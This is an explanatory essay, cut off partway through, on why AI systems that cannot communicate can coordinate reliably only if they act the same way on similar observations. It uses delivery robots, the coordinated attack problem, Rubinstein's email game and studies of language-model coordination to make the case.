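# Why coordination between AI systems depends on acting the same way on similar inputs

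## Separate AI systems and the problem of coordinating them

Many AI systems now do more than answer questions. They place orders, drive vehicles, run code and move goods. In an LLM agent, for instance, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text, chooses the actions. When several such systems work in the same place, the outcome often depends on whether their actions are compatible. Two cars that meet in a narrow street must both keep left or both keep right, and two programs that exchange data must use the same format.

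AI systems that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, uses the word miscoordination for agents that have a clear common objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. If such agents can communicate, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. According to the survey, better communication should therefore remove many coordination problems. Coordination remains hard when communicating takes too long, costs too much or reveals private data. Each system then has to act on the information it already has, without being sure what the others will do.

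### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, must meet so that A can hand over a parcel. The building has a north door and a south door, which are equally convenient, and the robots have no radio contact. Each robot scores 1 if they go to the same door and 0 if they go to different doors.

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes south** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

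An observation is all the input a system has when it must act. For robot A, that might be a delivery order, a map and a camera image; robot B has a different camera image and perhaps a differently worded order. For an LLM agent, the observation includes the prompt and any other text in its context. A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. "Always go north" is a policy, and so is "go north seven times out of ten". *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the general version of this set-up, in which each agent sees only part of a common situation and all the agents receive one shared reward. Each agent's policy maps its past observations and actions to probabilities for its next action.

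The table shows a coordination game, in which both players gain by matching. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that neither robot could do better by changing its own choice while the other stays put. The two outcomes are also equally good, so the payoffs alone don't determine which door to choose. If A thinks that B will go north with probability *q*, A succeeds with probability *q* by going north and 1 − *q* by going south, so A should go north whenever *q* is above one half. But *q* depends on what B expects A to do, and B has the same problem. More intelligence lets A work out what B thinks that A thinks that B will do, but it doesn't give A an initial reason to favour either door. Nor does a shared goal, which the robots already have. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, likewise observe that agents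 in a game of this form risk a mismatch if they pick at random or from some private bias.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot that knows only the payoffs can guarantee at best a 1/*n* chance of matching its partner, where *n* is the number of options. Picking uniformly at random achieves this whatever the partner does. No strategy can guarantee more, because a partner who also picks uniformly will match any given choice only 1/*n* of the time. The best guarantee is therefore one in two with two doors and one in ten with ten.

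People usually beat these odds by using something outside the payoffs. In a game devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, two players win if they both name heads or both name tails, and most people say heads. An option that stands out like this is called a focal point. It works only because the players have the same labels for their options. The robots may have a focal point too if both maps mark the north door as the main entrance, but they probably don't if only A's map does.

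Extra reasoning has not proved a good way for AI systems to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs a set of matching questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. For two models whose reasoning effort they could vary, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, more effort did not improve matching and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order. Both models are fairly small and come from one developer, so the result may not carry over to stronger ones. Still, one would expect this result in a problem where the models lack shared information.

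One way to supply that ingredient is a convention, which is one of several equally workable ways of matching actions and works only if all parties use it. Two robots could meet at either the north door or the south door, but they will miss each other if they follow different conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a small experiment with conflicting conventions. The experimenters trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving practice, in which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian practice of pulling to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the failures came from the conflicting conventions rather than a lack of skill, and a better driver would presumably have followed its own country's rule more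 faithfully and blocked the road just as often.

Sharing a convention may still not be enough if neither robot can count on the other to follow it. Suppose the operator sends each robot a private message naming the north door. A now knows the plan but does not know whether B's message arrived. If A learns that it did, A may still not know whether B knows that A knows. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A notice that both robots read in plain view of each other comes close to this. Hu and colleagues assume common knowledge of the game's rules and rewards, but not of the policies each side has prepared.

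### What two systems share

How much one system can count on in another depends on where the two came from. Three pairings matter most.

The most similar AI systems are copies of one model with different contexts. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, and therefore the same policy. Their observations differ because one copy may have a longer conversation, a differently worded instruction or the output of a different tool. This arrangement is common, since a company that runs twenty agents often runs twenty copies of one model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in games with a single round and no communication, after telling each of thirteen models that its counterpart was running the same model. In two-player games, the two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, came close to the best joint result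 in several types of game. Most of the smaller models, whose weights are public, achieved only part of the possible gain.

Separately trained runs of one method have less in common. They use the same learning procedure on the same task, but each starts from its own random seed, the number that determines a program's seemingly random choices, and ends with its own weights. The resulting policies can therefore act differently even on identical observations. Researchers differ on what counts as "one method". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict version in which designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but may not share seeds, parameters or code.

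Systems from different developers may share only the task and the public world around it. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet every day in traffic situations that are new to all of them. LLMs from different developers have more in common, because they are trained on much the same text. Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen LLMs to name a city, a colour, a flower and so on, with a reward only for giving the same answer as another LLM. Copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, and pairs of different models agreed 53% of the time. Human pairs with the same incentive agreed 31% of the time.

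The 72% figure was measured with two copies that had received the same instruction, word for word, so their disagreement came from randomness in how a model produces its answers. The experiment did not measure how much more the copies would have disagreed if their contexts had differed, as they usually do outside the laboratory.

### Consistency, repeatability and predictability

Repeatability, consistency and predictability are different properties. Repeatability is acting the same way each time on an identical observation. An engineer can test it by giving robot A the same order, map and image ten times and counting how often it heads for the same door. Consistency is acting the same way on different observations that are similar in a stated sense. The engineer can test it by changing the order from "bring the parcel to B" to "deliver the parcel to B" and checking whether the robot still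 picks the same door. Predictability is how well a partner can forecast the action from what the partner knows. The engineer can test it by asking B, before the trip, where A will go.

A robot can have one of these properties and lack another. If A goes north whenever the order says "bring" and south whenever it says "deliver", it is perfectly repeatable but not consistent. A partner with access to this rule and A's order could still predict A perfectly. A robot that goes south on every order is both repeatable and consistent, but another firm's robot with no information about its behavior could predict its direction no better than chance.

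An LLM's output may not be repeatable even with random selection turned off. Models normally pick each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, but commercial services still give varying answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. According to the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is that server load varies, which changes how many requests the machine processes together and slightly alters the arithmetic. Engineers can remove this effect, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing so. The fix does not make a model more consistent across similar inputs, since it may still respond differently to a paraphrase of the same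 prompt.

The literature on reliability uses some of the same words with other meanings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" to mean repeatability, as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Their "predictability" concerns whether an agent's confidence matches its actual success rate. Their "prompt robustness", the ability to cope with reworded instructions, is closest to consistency as defined above.

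Rabanser and colleagues ran fifteen models five times on each task. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36. Scores were modest for every model, and sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. These measures can miss differences in behavior that matter for coordination, because they track only whether a model succeeds. Prompt robustness, for example, compares the success rate on reworded tasks with the success rate on the originals. If a test counts arrival at either of two doors as a success, a robot that switches doors with every rewording gets a perfect robustness score, even when it fails to meet a partner waiting at the other door.

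### Training on feedback

Policies like these mostly come from training, and much of that training uses feedback. In feedback-optimised training, a policy acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The score, or reward, may come from an environment (the parcel arrived), an automatic checker (the code passed its tests) or people who rate answers. The cycle repeats, often millions of times.

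One of the simplest versions, which Claus and Boutilier studied, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. After each attempt the agent moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction of the way towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Both robots start with an estimate of 0 for each door and use a learning rate of 0.1. They try doors at random until they happen to meet, say at the north door. Each robot's estimate for north then rises to 0.1, while south stays at 0. Both are now slightly more likely to choose north, so they are more likely to meet there again and raise the estimate further. Before long they meet at the north door every time. If they had first met at the south door, they would probably have settled there instead. In Claus and Boutilier's trials, each of two equally good solutions emerged about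 half the time. Training an LLM on feedback follows the same cycle, although it changes a vast number of weights instead of a short list of estimates.

The two robots in this example learned together. Pairing an agent with the partner it was trained with is called self-play, and in many systems a single program controls both sides throughout training. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, and they can perform drastically worse. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Some learn to swerve left and others right, and in cross-play they crash half the time. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play between runs that differ only in their seeds from cross-play between different training methods.

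Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting. Under the usual rules, which *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out, the designers may agree on a learning rule in advance, but each must implement it alone, and they are not allowed to agree on random seeds. When two agents train together, their reward doesn't depend on how well either would do with a stranger. Meta AI (2022) describes agents that learn from reward as prone to developing private codes, such as using the letter A to mean blue pieces, which independently trained agents cannot understand.

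In the building with two doors, A and B will never have exactly the same observation. Their cameras point in different directions, and their orders may be worded differently. If such details can change which door either robot chooses, the robots may fail to coordinate even when both have learned the same convention. The claim at issue is therefore that separate AI systems that cannot check what the other will do can coordinate reliably only if each acts the same way on sufficiently similar observations. Is that true, and if so, how similar must the observations be? Does training on feedback, which rewards a policy for scoring well with the partners and inputs it happened to encounter, make AI systems more or less likely to behave this way?

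## The argument from similar observations to the same action

The argument for this claim has no single author. Its parts come from distributed computing, game theory and philosophy, and together they give four premises:

1. The systems succeed only if their actions match.
2. They see the same situation through observations that differ slightly.
3. Neither system knows exactly what the other observed.
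4. They cannot settle the matter by reliable communication before they act.

To match every time, the systems must take the same action on any two observations that can occur together in one situation. Because these pairs overlap, the requirement is severe: it can force the systems to take the same action even on observations that never occur together.

### How small differences form a chain

Suppose the north door is quicker when its queue is short, and the south door is quicker when that queue is long. The operator wants the two robots to meet at the quicker door, but it matters more that they meet at all. Each robot counts the queue with its own camera, and their counts can differ by one.

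Say that A goes north when it counts ten people. B may have counted eleven, so B must go north at eleven. But when B counts eleven, A may have counted twelve, so A must go north at twelve too. Five observations form a chain in this way:

A counts 10 — B counts 11 — A counts 12 — B counts 13 — A counts 14

| A counts | B counts | What matching requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | B goes north at 11, because A goes north at 10 |
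| 12 | 11 | A goes north at 12, because B goes north at 11 |
| 12 | 13 | B goes north at 13, because A goes north at 12 |
| 14 | 13 | A goes north at 14, because B goes north at 13 |

The chain continues past fourteen, so if A goes north when it counts nobody, both robots must go north even when the queue reaches the street.

In general, let *f*(*a*) be the action that A takes on observation *a*, and *g*(*b*) the action that B takes on observation *b*. Two observations *a* and *b* are linked if one situation can produce both. If A and B take the same action in every possible situation, then *f*(*a*) = *g*(*b*) for every link. In a chain from *a*₁ to *b*₁ to *a*₂ and onwards, the first link gives *f*(*a*₁) = *g*(*b*₁), the next gives *g*(*b*₁) = *f*(*a*₂), and so on, so the action is the same along the whole chain. Two systems that always match therefore cannot act differently on two observations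 connected by a chain of small steps, even when there is good reason to.

The robots cannot guarantee a match by choosing independently at random. If A goes north with probability *p* and B independently goes north with probability *q*, they miss each other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This is zero only if *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1. To always match, each robot must therefore make the same choice every time it observes the same thing, unless the robots' random choices come from a shared source, which would then be part of what both observe.

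The proof depends only on which observations can occur together, not on whether they are similar. Similarity matters in practice because two views of the same situation usually resemble each other. A system that acts the same way on similar observations will therefore act the same way on most pairs of observations that can occur together.

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) used a closely related graph to study networks of computers. Each node in their graph is a moment in a possible history of the network, and a line joins two nodes if some computer has the same information in both. They showed that a fact is common knowledge among all the computers at one node exactly when it is true at every node that can be reached from there by following lines. In these terms, robots that always match can vary their action only with facts that are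 common knowledge between them. In the example, "more than five people are queuing" is never common knowledge, even when both robots count fourteen.

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses a closely related argument in philosophy. Two perfectly rational contestants in a game show, Roman and Columba, see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, which the hosts then replace with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press a button, each wins $1,000. If the mast is not taller, or if only one of them presses, anyone who pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so it is obviously taller. But if it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it looks 299 cm tall to her, then for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. Two hundred such steps lead down to 100 cm, and Lederman concludes that the two do not have common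 knowledge that the new mast is taller than the first.

The chain result gives a conclusion about action that parallels the one about knowledge. If Roman and Columba never fail to match, they either press for every mast, even the short ones, or never press at all. Neither is sensible. A sensible pair would press whenever the mast looked taller than, say, 150 cm, and accept an occasional mismatch near that height. Such a height is a switch point, an observation at which a policy changes from one action to another.

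Bozdag and Roy (2025) defend the common-sense view that the height of the mast is public. They rely on the philosopher David Lewis's account of common knowledge, which can hold even when the endless series of "he knows that she knows" does not. This may well justify the everyday idea of a public fact, but it doesn't remove the links, because under any account of knowledge they depend on which observations can occur together.

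### Messages that may not arrive

If robot A can send its count to the other robot, and both know exactly when the message will arrive, they can solve the problem by both acting on A's number. But this may not work if messages can get lost.

The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start without a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

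General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends back a confirmation. B can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm the confirmation, and so on. To show that no number of messages is enough, suppose that *k* delivered messages do not suffice but *k* + 1 do. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must also attack even if the message did not arrive. So *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. The generals don't attack if no messages are delivered, so they never attack, even if every message arrives.

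The chain result applies here, with the number of delivered messages in place of the queue. A message becomes part of its receiver's observation, but its sender observes the same thing whether or not it arrives. Each message that could be lost therefore links the case where it arrives to the case where it doesn't, and the chain leads back to the night when no message arrived.

The assumption that the generals start without a plan is essential, because if they had agreed in advance to attack at dawn whatever happened, they could do so without sending any messages. Unreliable messages prevent them only from being certain of acting together in response to news that just one of them has. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when communication may fail, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

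Guaranteed delivery is not enough either if the timing is uncertain. In another example, a message from one computer to another arrives either at once or after a delay of ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when the sender's wait began, so it must wait as well. Each further level of "knows that the other knows" takes another ε seconds, and there is no last level. A shared clock solves the problem if the message includes the time it was sent, because both computers then know when the longest possible delay has passed.

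Real clocks and networks always have some timing error, so strictly speaking they cannot create new common knowledge. For many tasks this hardly matters. A robot that can wait at the door for a few seconds, for example, doesn't need another robot to arrive at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge that is enough for actions within ε seconds of each other, and a broadcast provides it if its arrival times vary by no more than ε.

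Robots with a reliable link can also use it only when they need to. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for two robots that have gathered different data. Each robot first finds the best joint action given its own data. It then works out which joint action the other robot would choose for each observation that robot might have made, and which one the other robot would expect it to choose. If all of these actions are the same, the robot sends nothing. Otherwise it shares data and repeats the test.

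The procedure guarantees that the robots choose the same joint action, even though their beliefs may still differ. This does not conflict with the coordinated attack result, because the guarantee assumes instantaneous, noise-free communication. Kundu and colleagues also point out that the robots are unlikely to pass the strict test without frequent communication. This is consistent with the chain result, since the test fails whenever one of the partner's possible observations lies across a switch point. Their looser version requires only some of the possible observations to favour the same action. It needs fewer messages, but in some cases it offers only a probability of agreement.

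### Public signals and gaps

A public signal can break the chain even if the robots exchange no messages. If a display in the corridor reads either NORTH or SOUTH and both robots always see it, one robot can never see NORTH while the other sees SOUTH. The chain therefore splits into two, and the robots can use a different door for each sign and still match every time.

The signal has to be public, as a puzzle in Halpern and Moses shows. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. If *k* children are muddy, the muddy children all answer yes at the *k*th question. When two or more are muddy, every child can already see that the announcement is true, but if the father had instead told each child privately, without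 the others knowing, none of them could ever have worked out the answer. The operator's private messages naming the north door have the same weakness.

If one robot can miss the display, "A sees no sign" can occur together with "B sees NORTH", so the two observations are linked again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a pedestrian who does not notice a red light and walks out in front of motorists who have all seen that it is their turn.

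A gap between the possible situations works like a sign. If the queue always has either fewer than five people or more than twenty, one robot never gets a low count while another gets a high one, so the robots can safely act differently in the two cases. People may benefit from something similar. Lederman notes that we perceive some features, such as being a face or a mast, as the same despite small changes in appearance.

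Engineers cannot create a gap just by rounding. If each robot rounds its count to the nearest ten, counts of fourteen and fifteen become ten and twenty, and the two robots can still go to different doors. Rounding makes a policy constant over a wider range, but it leaves a boundary at each end. A gap exists only if no situation falls near the boundary. If the queue can have any length from zero to thirty, the chain is complete, even if a queue of twelve almost never occurs.

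### Accepting some failures

People coordinate well enough without a guarantee that they will act together. In *Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay by Abram Demski, one message in a hundred between the two generals is lost. Alice writes "I will attack at noon" and attacks at noon. Bob attacks if he gets the message. They attack together 99 times in 100, and neither could do better by changing plans, as long as the losses from attacking alone are not too great. Halpern and Moses also accept that it is easy to devise a plan with a high probability of success if messages are likely enough to arrive.

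A small chance of failure can do far more damage than this suggests. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which two players exchange any number of confirmations and still cannot use what they have learned. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna. The world is in an ordinary state with probability 0.51 and in a special state with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi sees which. Each player chooses a safe or a risky action. Players gain *M* if they match on the right action, and a player who takes the risky action alone loses *L*, which is larger than *M*.

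| | Ordinary state | Special state |
|---|---|---|
| **Both take the safe action** | *M* each | 0 each |
| **Both take the risky action** | 0 each | *M* each |
| **Only one takes the risky action** | −*L* for that player, 0 for the other | −*L* for that player, 0 for the other |

In the special state, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. If each message has a 0.01 chance of being lost, an average of 99 arrive before the exchange stops.

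Let *M* be 1 and *L* be 2. The players' reasoning then runs as follows:

1. In the ordinary state, Lizzi takes the safe action.
2. If Joanna has received nothing, either the state is ordinary (probability 0.51) or it is special and the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The ordinary state is about a hundred times as likely, so Joanna takes the safe action.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message went missing (0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that Joanna received nothing, and will take the safe action, is therefore about 0.5025. The risky action would earn Lizzi at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. The safe action earns her 0, so she takes it.
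4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she faces the same odds about Lizzi, and she also takes the safe action.

The same step applies to every higher number. Rubinstein showed that there is only one equilibrium in which Lizzi takes the safe action in the ordinary state, and in it both players also take the safe action in the special state, however many messages have arrived. Even after fifty confirmations each, when both know that the state is special and know that the other knows, through dozens of levels, they still give up the gain. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, the result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically and can extend to more than two players.

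Lizzi does worse than Alice even though she has more information. Alice receives no confirmations, so she always thinks it 99% likely that Bob has her message. Lizzi sees exactly where the exchange stopped, but wherever it stopped, there is a slightly more than 50% chance that Joanna is one step behind her.

Common *p*-belief, the central concept in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989), makes this difference precise. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has happened that leads everyone to assign the fact a probability of at least *p*. When Alice's message arrives, Bob is certain that it did and Alice thinks it 99% likely, so its arrival is 0.99-evident. If success gains *M* and a lone attack loses *L*, attacking is worthwhile when *pM*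 exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *M*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the threshold is two thirds, well below Alice and Bob's 0.99.

Lizzi and Joanna never reach a useful degree of common *p*-belief. One example is the event that both computers have sent at least five messages. If Lizzi's has sent exactly five, she thinks it only 49.75% likely that Joanna's has also sent five. The same is true for every other number, so none of these events is even 0.5-evident. Morris (1999) shows that replacing knowledge with probable belief gives very different concepts depending on the exact definition. Two people can have many levels of "she thinks it likely that the other thinks it likely" without any useful degree of common *p*-belief.

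A reader's comment on *Contra Common Knowledge* suggests that people would stop counting and treat any number of confirmations from about five upwards as the same. This works well for Lizzi and Joanna. If both take the risky action whenever their own computer has sent five or more messages, in the special state they succeed about 91% of the time, one of them acts alone about 0.9% of the time, and otherwise both play safe. Because Lizzi no longer distinguishes five messages from fifty, when her computer has sent five or more she can be 99% confident that Joanna's has too.

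This consistency helps only if the players stick to it. If Lizzi again chose the best action for each exact number, she would play safe at five. Joanna would then play safe at five, Lizzi at six, and so on until the arrangement unravelled. Demski agrees that grouping observations could work but finds it unsatisfying without a principled rule for when to group them, since any particular procedure seems fragile and arbitrary. He also suggests that real players may avoid the unravelling because each doubts that the other will follow the reasoning all the way. That may be true of people, but it is a weak basis for designing machines meant to reason well.

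*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that players can also coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. Neither player then depends on confirmations from the other.

If some failures are acceptable, the argument's conclusion is weaker. A system can then switch actions at some points along the chain, provided that both systems switch at nearly the same points and few situations fall near them. How often they fail depends on how much their observations differ.

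### Learning what the partner does

Systems that interact repeatedly can observe each other's actions. Demski argues that people coordinate mostly by predicting what others will do from what they have done before, and that this explains more real-world coordination than common knowledge does.

In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) tested artificial agents with and without this opportunity. In their lever game, two agents choose among three levers whose values vary around an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The agents earn a lever's value if they both pull it, and lose 2 if they pull different levers. Each agent sees only its own version of the values, with random errors added. The errors follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so any two observations can occur together. To be certain of matching, a pair would have to pull the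 same lever every time, whatever values it saw. That would earn 5 on average, compared with about 6.7 for a pair that could see the true values and always pulled the best lever.

In the one-round version, each agent has only its own observation. In the longer version, the agents play for 16 steps and see what their partner did at the previous step. Anwar and colleagues trained some agents with many levels of error, so they learned to deal with partners who saw better or worse than they did. In the longer game, when one of these agents saw the true values and its partner saw very inaccurate ones, they performed about as well as if both had seen the true values. The partner could follow the better-informed agent. The training helped little in the one-round game or when only one of the two agents had received it.

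Learning about a partner is therefore a limited exception to the argument. The first meeting still has to go well if a mistake is dangerous, as it is for cars. The lever game is also unusually easy to learn, because the values stay the same for all 16 steps and an agent can copy what its partner just did. Most systems never face exactly the same situation twice. Even after repeated meetings, B has to predict what A will do with a new order from what A did with similar ones, and that works only if A treats similar orders alike.

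### Consistent systems with opposite conventions

Consistency is necessary for guaranteed matching, but not sufficient. If A always goes north and B always goes south, each is perfectly consistent and repeatable, but they never meet. In the notation of the proof, *f* and *g* are both constant along the chain, but their values differ. The driving models that had learned American and Indian rules for emergency vehicles failed to match in the same way.

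Agents trained in self-play have a milder form of the problem. Anwar and colleagues found that in all their environments, these agents coordinated well with themselves but generally badly with others.

The risk grows with the number of cases a convention distinguishes. If the observations fall into *c* groups and there are *n* actions, there are *nᶜ* conventions under which two systems would always match. With two doors and one group, there are two conventions, so designers who choose independently and at random will agree half the time. With three groups there are eight, and the designers will agree on all three groups only one time in eight. A public sign that lets the robots respond to more of the world therefore requires their designers to agree on more in advance.

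Copies of one model avoid this problem because they share a policy, so *f* and *g* are the same function. If that function gives the same action on any two observations that can occur together, the copies will choose the same action without having agreed on a convention. Systems from different developers need both this consistency and a way to arrive at the same convention.

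## How often small differences cause a mismatch

Suppose sensors give the north door a congestion score *x*, a whole number from 0 to 99, with each value equally likely. Robot A always reads *x* exactly, while Robot B reads *x* half the time and *x* + 1 the other half, counting 100 as 99. Both robots run the same policy, which sends them north if the score they read is below 50 and south otherwise.

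The robots miss each other only when A reads 49 and B reads 50. The score is 49 on one trip in a hundred, and B reads one too high on half of those trips, so the mismatch rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. Each additional switch point adds another score where this can happen. A shared policy with *K* switch points therefore has a mismatch rate of *K*/200, or 10% for twenty switch points. A policy that sends a robot north on even scores and south on odd ones has 99 switch points and fails 49.5% of the time, about as often as if each robot chose its direction by tossing a coin.

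The mismatch rate also equals the number of switch points times the average gap between the two readings (here half a point), divided by the length of the scale. Doubling the average gap therefore raises the rate as much as doubling the number of switch points, as long as the switch points are further apart than the readings. The formula also assumes that all scores are equally common. If the score were 49 on a tenth of all trips, the single switch point at 50 would cause a mismatch on 5% of trips instead of 0.5%.

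Even at a rate of 0.5%, the robots have a 39% chance of missing each other at least once in a hundred trips. Adding more robots makes little difference. If nineteen robots like B had to meet A, all twenty would still meet unless the score was 49, so they would fail on at most 1% of trips.

The robots mismatch far more often when their conventions differ. If A switches to the south door at 50 and B switches at 60, then at every score from 50 to 58, A goes south and B goes north, whatever B reads. At 59, they go to different doors half the time. The mismatch rate is 9.5%, nineteen times the rate for a shared switch point. Perfect readings would eliminate mismatches under a shared policy, but here they would raise the rate to 10%, because the robots would go to different doors at every score from 50 to 59.

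### What responding to the score must earn

A policy that always goes north never fails, but it ignores the score. Whether a more responsive policy is worth using depends on how large its gains are and how many scores they cover.

Suppose a meeting at the north door, the usual choice, pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. A meeting at the south door pays 1 + *g* on a run of *w* neighbouring scores within the scale, and no more than 1 elsewhere. If both robots go south whenever they read a score in the run, their policy has a switch point at each end. At the score just below the run, B reads one too high half the time and goes south alone. At the top score of the run, B reads one too high half the time and goes north alone. Together, these mismatches reduce the pair's total payoff over the hundred possible scores by 1. The pair gains the bonus *g* at *w* − 1 of the scores in the run, and half the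 time at the top one.

The net gain over the hundred scores is *g*(*w* − ½) − 1, so responding is worthwhile only if *w* is greater than 1/*g* + ½.

| Bonus for the better door (*g*) | Shortest run worth responding to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 scores |
| 0.5 | 3 scores |
| 0.2 | 6 scores |
| 0.1 | 11 scores |
| 0.05 | 21 scores |
| 0.01 | none inside the scale |

A run that reaches the end of the scale can be about half as long, because it needs only one switch point. If the pair loses *L* in a mismatch instead of getting nothing, the run must be longer than (1 + *L*)/*g* + ½. With a 10% bonus and a loss of 9, the run would have to be longer than the whole scale, so the robots should always go north.

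The result changes if the operator scores each robot's choice without checking where the other robot went. Going south then earns 1 + *g* at any score in the run, however short the run is, so the best policy responds to every positive *g*.

Suppose the south door is 10% better at twenty isolated scores. If a robot goes south at exactly those scores, its choices average 1.02 when evaluated individually, which looks like an improvement on 1. But the policy has forty switch points, so the robots miss each other on 20% of trips, and the pair's average payoff falls to 0.81. Each choice is sensible by itself, and the loss appears only when the two robots' choices are evaluated together.

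### Errors without a fixed limit

Sensor errors often have no neat maximum. A common model for them is the normal distribution, the bell curve, in which large errors are rare but possible. Suppose that the two robots' readings follow this distribution with a correlation of *r*, where 1 means that the readings always move together and 0 means that they are unrelated. If both robots switch doors at the average reading, they disagree with probability

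arccos(*r*)/π

which is 14.4% for a correlation of 0.9 and 4.5% for a correlation of 0.99.

We can derive the formula by plotting each situation as a point with coordinates *a* and *z*, where *a* is A's reading and *z* is an independent random error. If we measure both robots' readings in standard deviations from the average, B's reading is *b* = *ra* + √(1 − *r*²)*z*. The points form a round cloud, so all directions from its centre are equally likely. A changes its action at the line *a* = 0 and B at the line *b* = 0. Both lines pass through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(*r*). The robots disagree when a point falls in either of the two wedges with that angle, which together take up 2 arccos(*r*) of the circle's 2π.

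The correlation between the robots' readings is a misleading guide to how often they disagree. At a correlation of 0.99, they still disagree on nearly one trip in twenty. If each reading is the true value plus an error of its own, the typical error is about a third as large as the spread of the true values at a correlation of 0.9, and about a tenth as large at 0.99. The mismatch rate falls roughly in line with the error, and is still 1.4% at a correlation of 0.999.

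Moving the switch point away from the average lowers the overall mismatch rate, because fewer situations fall near it. With a correlation of 0.99 and a switch point two standard deviations above the average, the robots disagree only about 0.6% of the time. But each robot takes the second action on only about 2.3% of trips, and when A takes it, B fails to join about 13% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the switch point is at the average. So the overall mismatch rate can be low even when a rare action fails often, such as an emergency stop that works only if both systems make it.

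### When each system has its own payoff

So far one operator has chosen the policy for both robots. Small differences have a further effect when each player chooses for itself and has its own payoff. Economists study this in global games. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defines these as games whose payoffs come from a random draw that each player observes with some error. Economists use them to model bank runs and currency attacks, where an action is worthwhile only if enough others join in.

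Yildiz's lecture in *Global Games* uses a two-player investment game. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests, and θ − 1 otherwise.

| | B invests | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players know θ exactly. If θ is below 0, neither should invest, whatever the other does. If θ is above 1, both should invest. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player does best by matching the other, so both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

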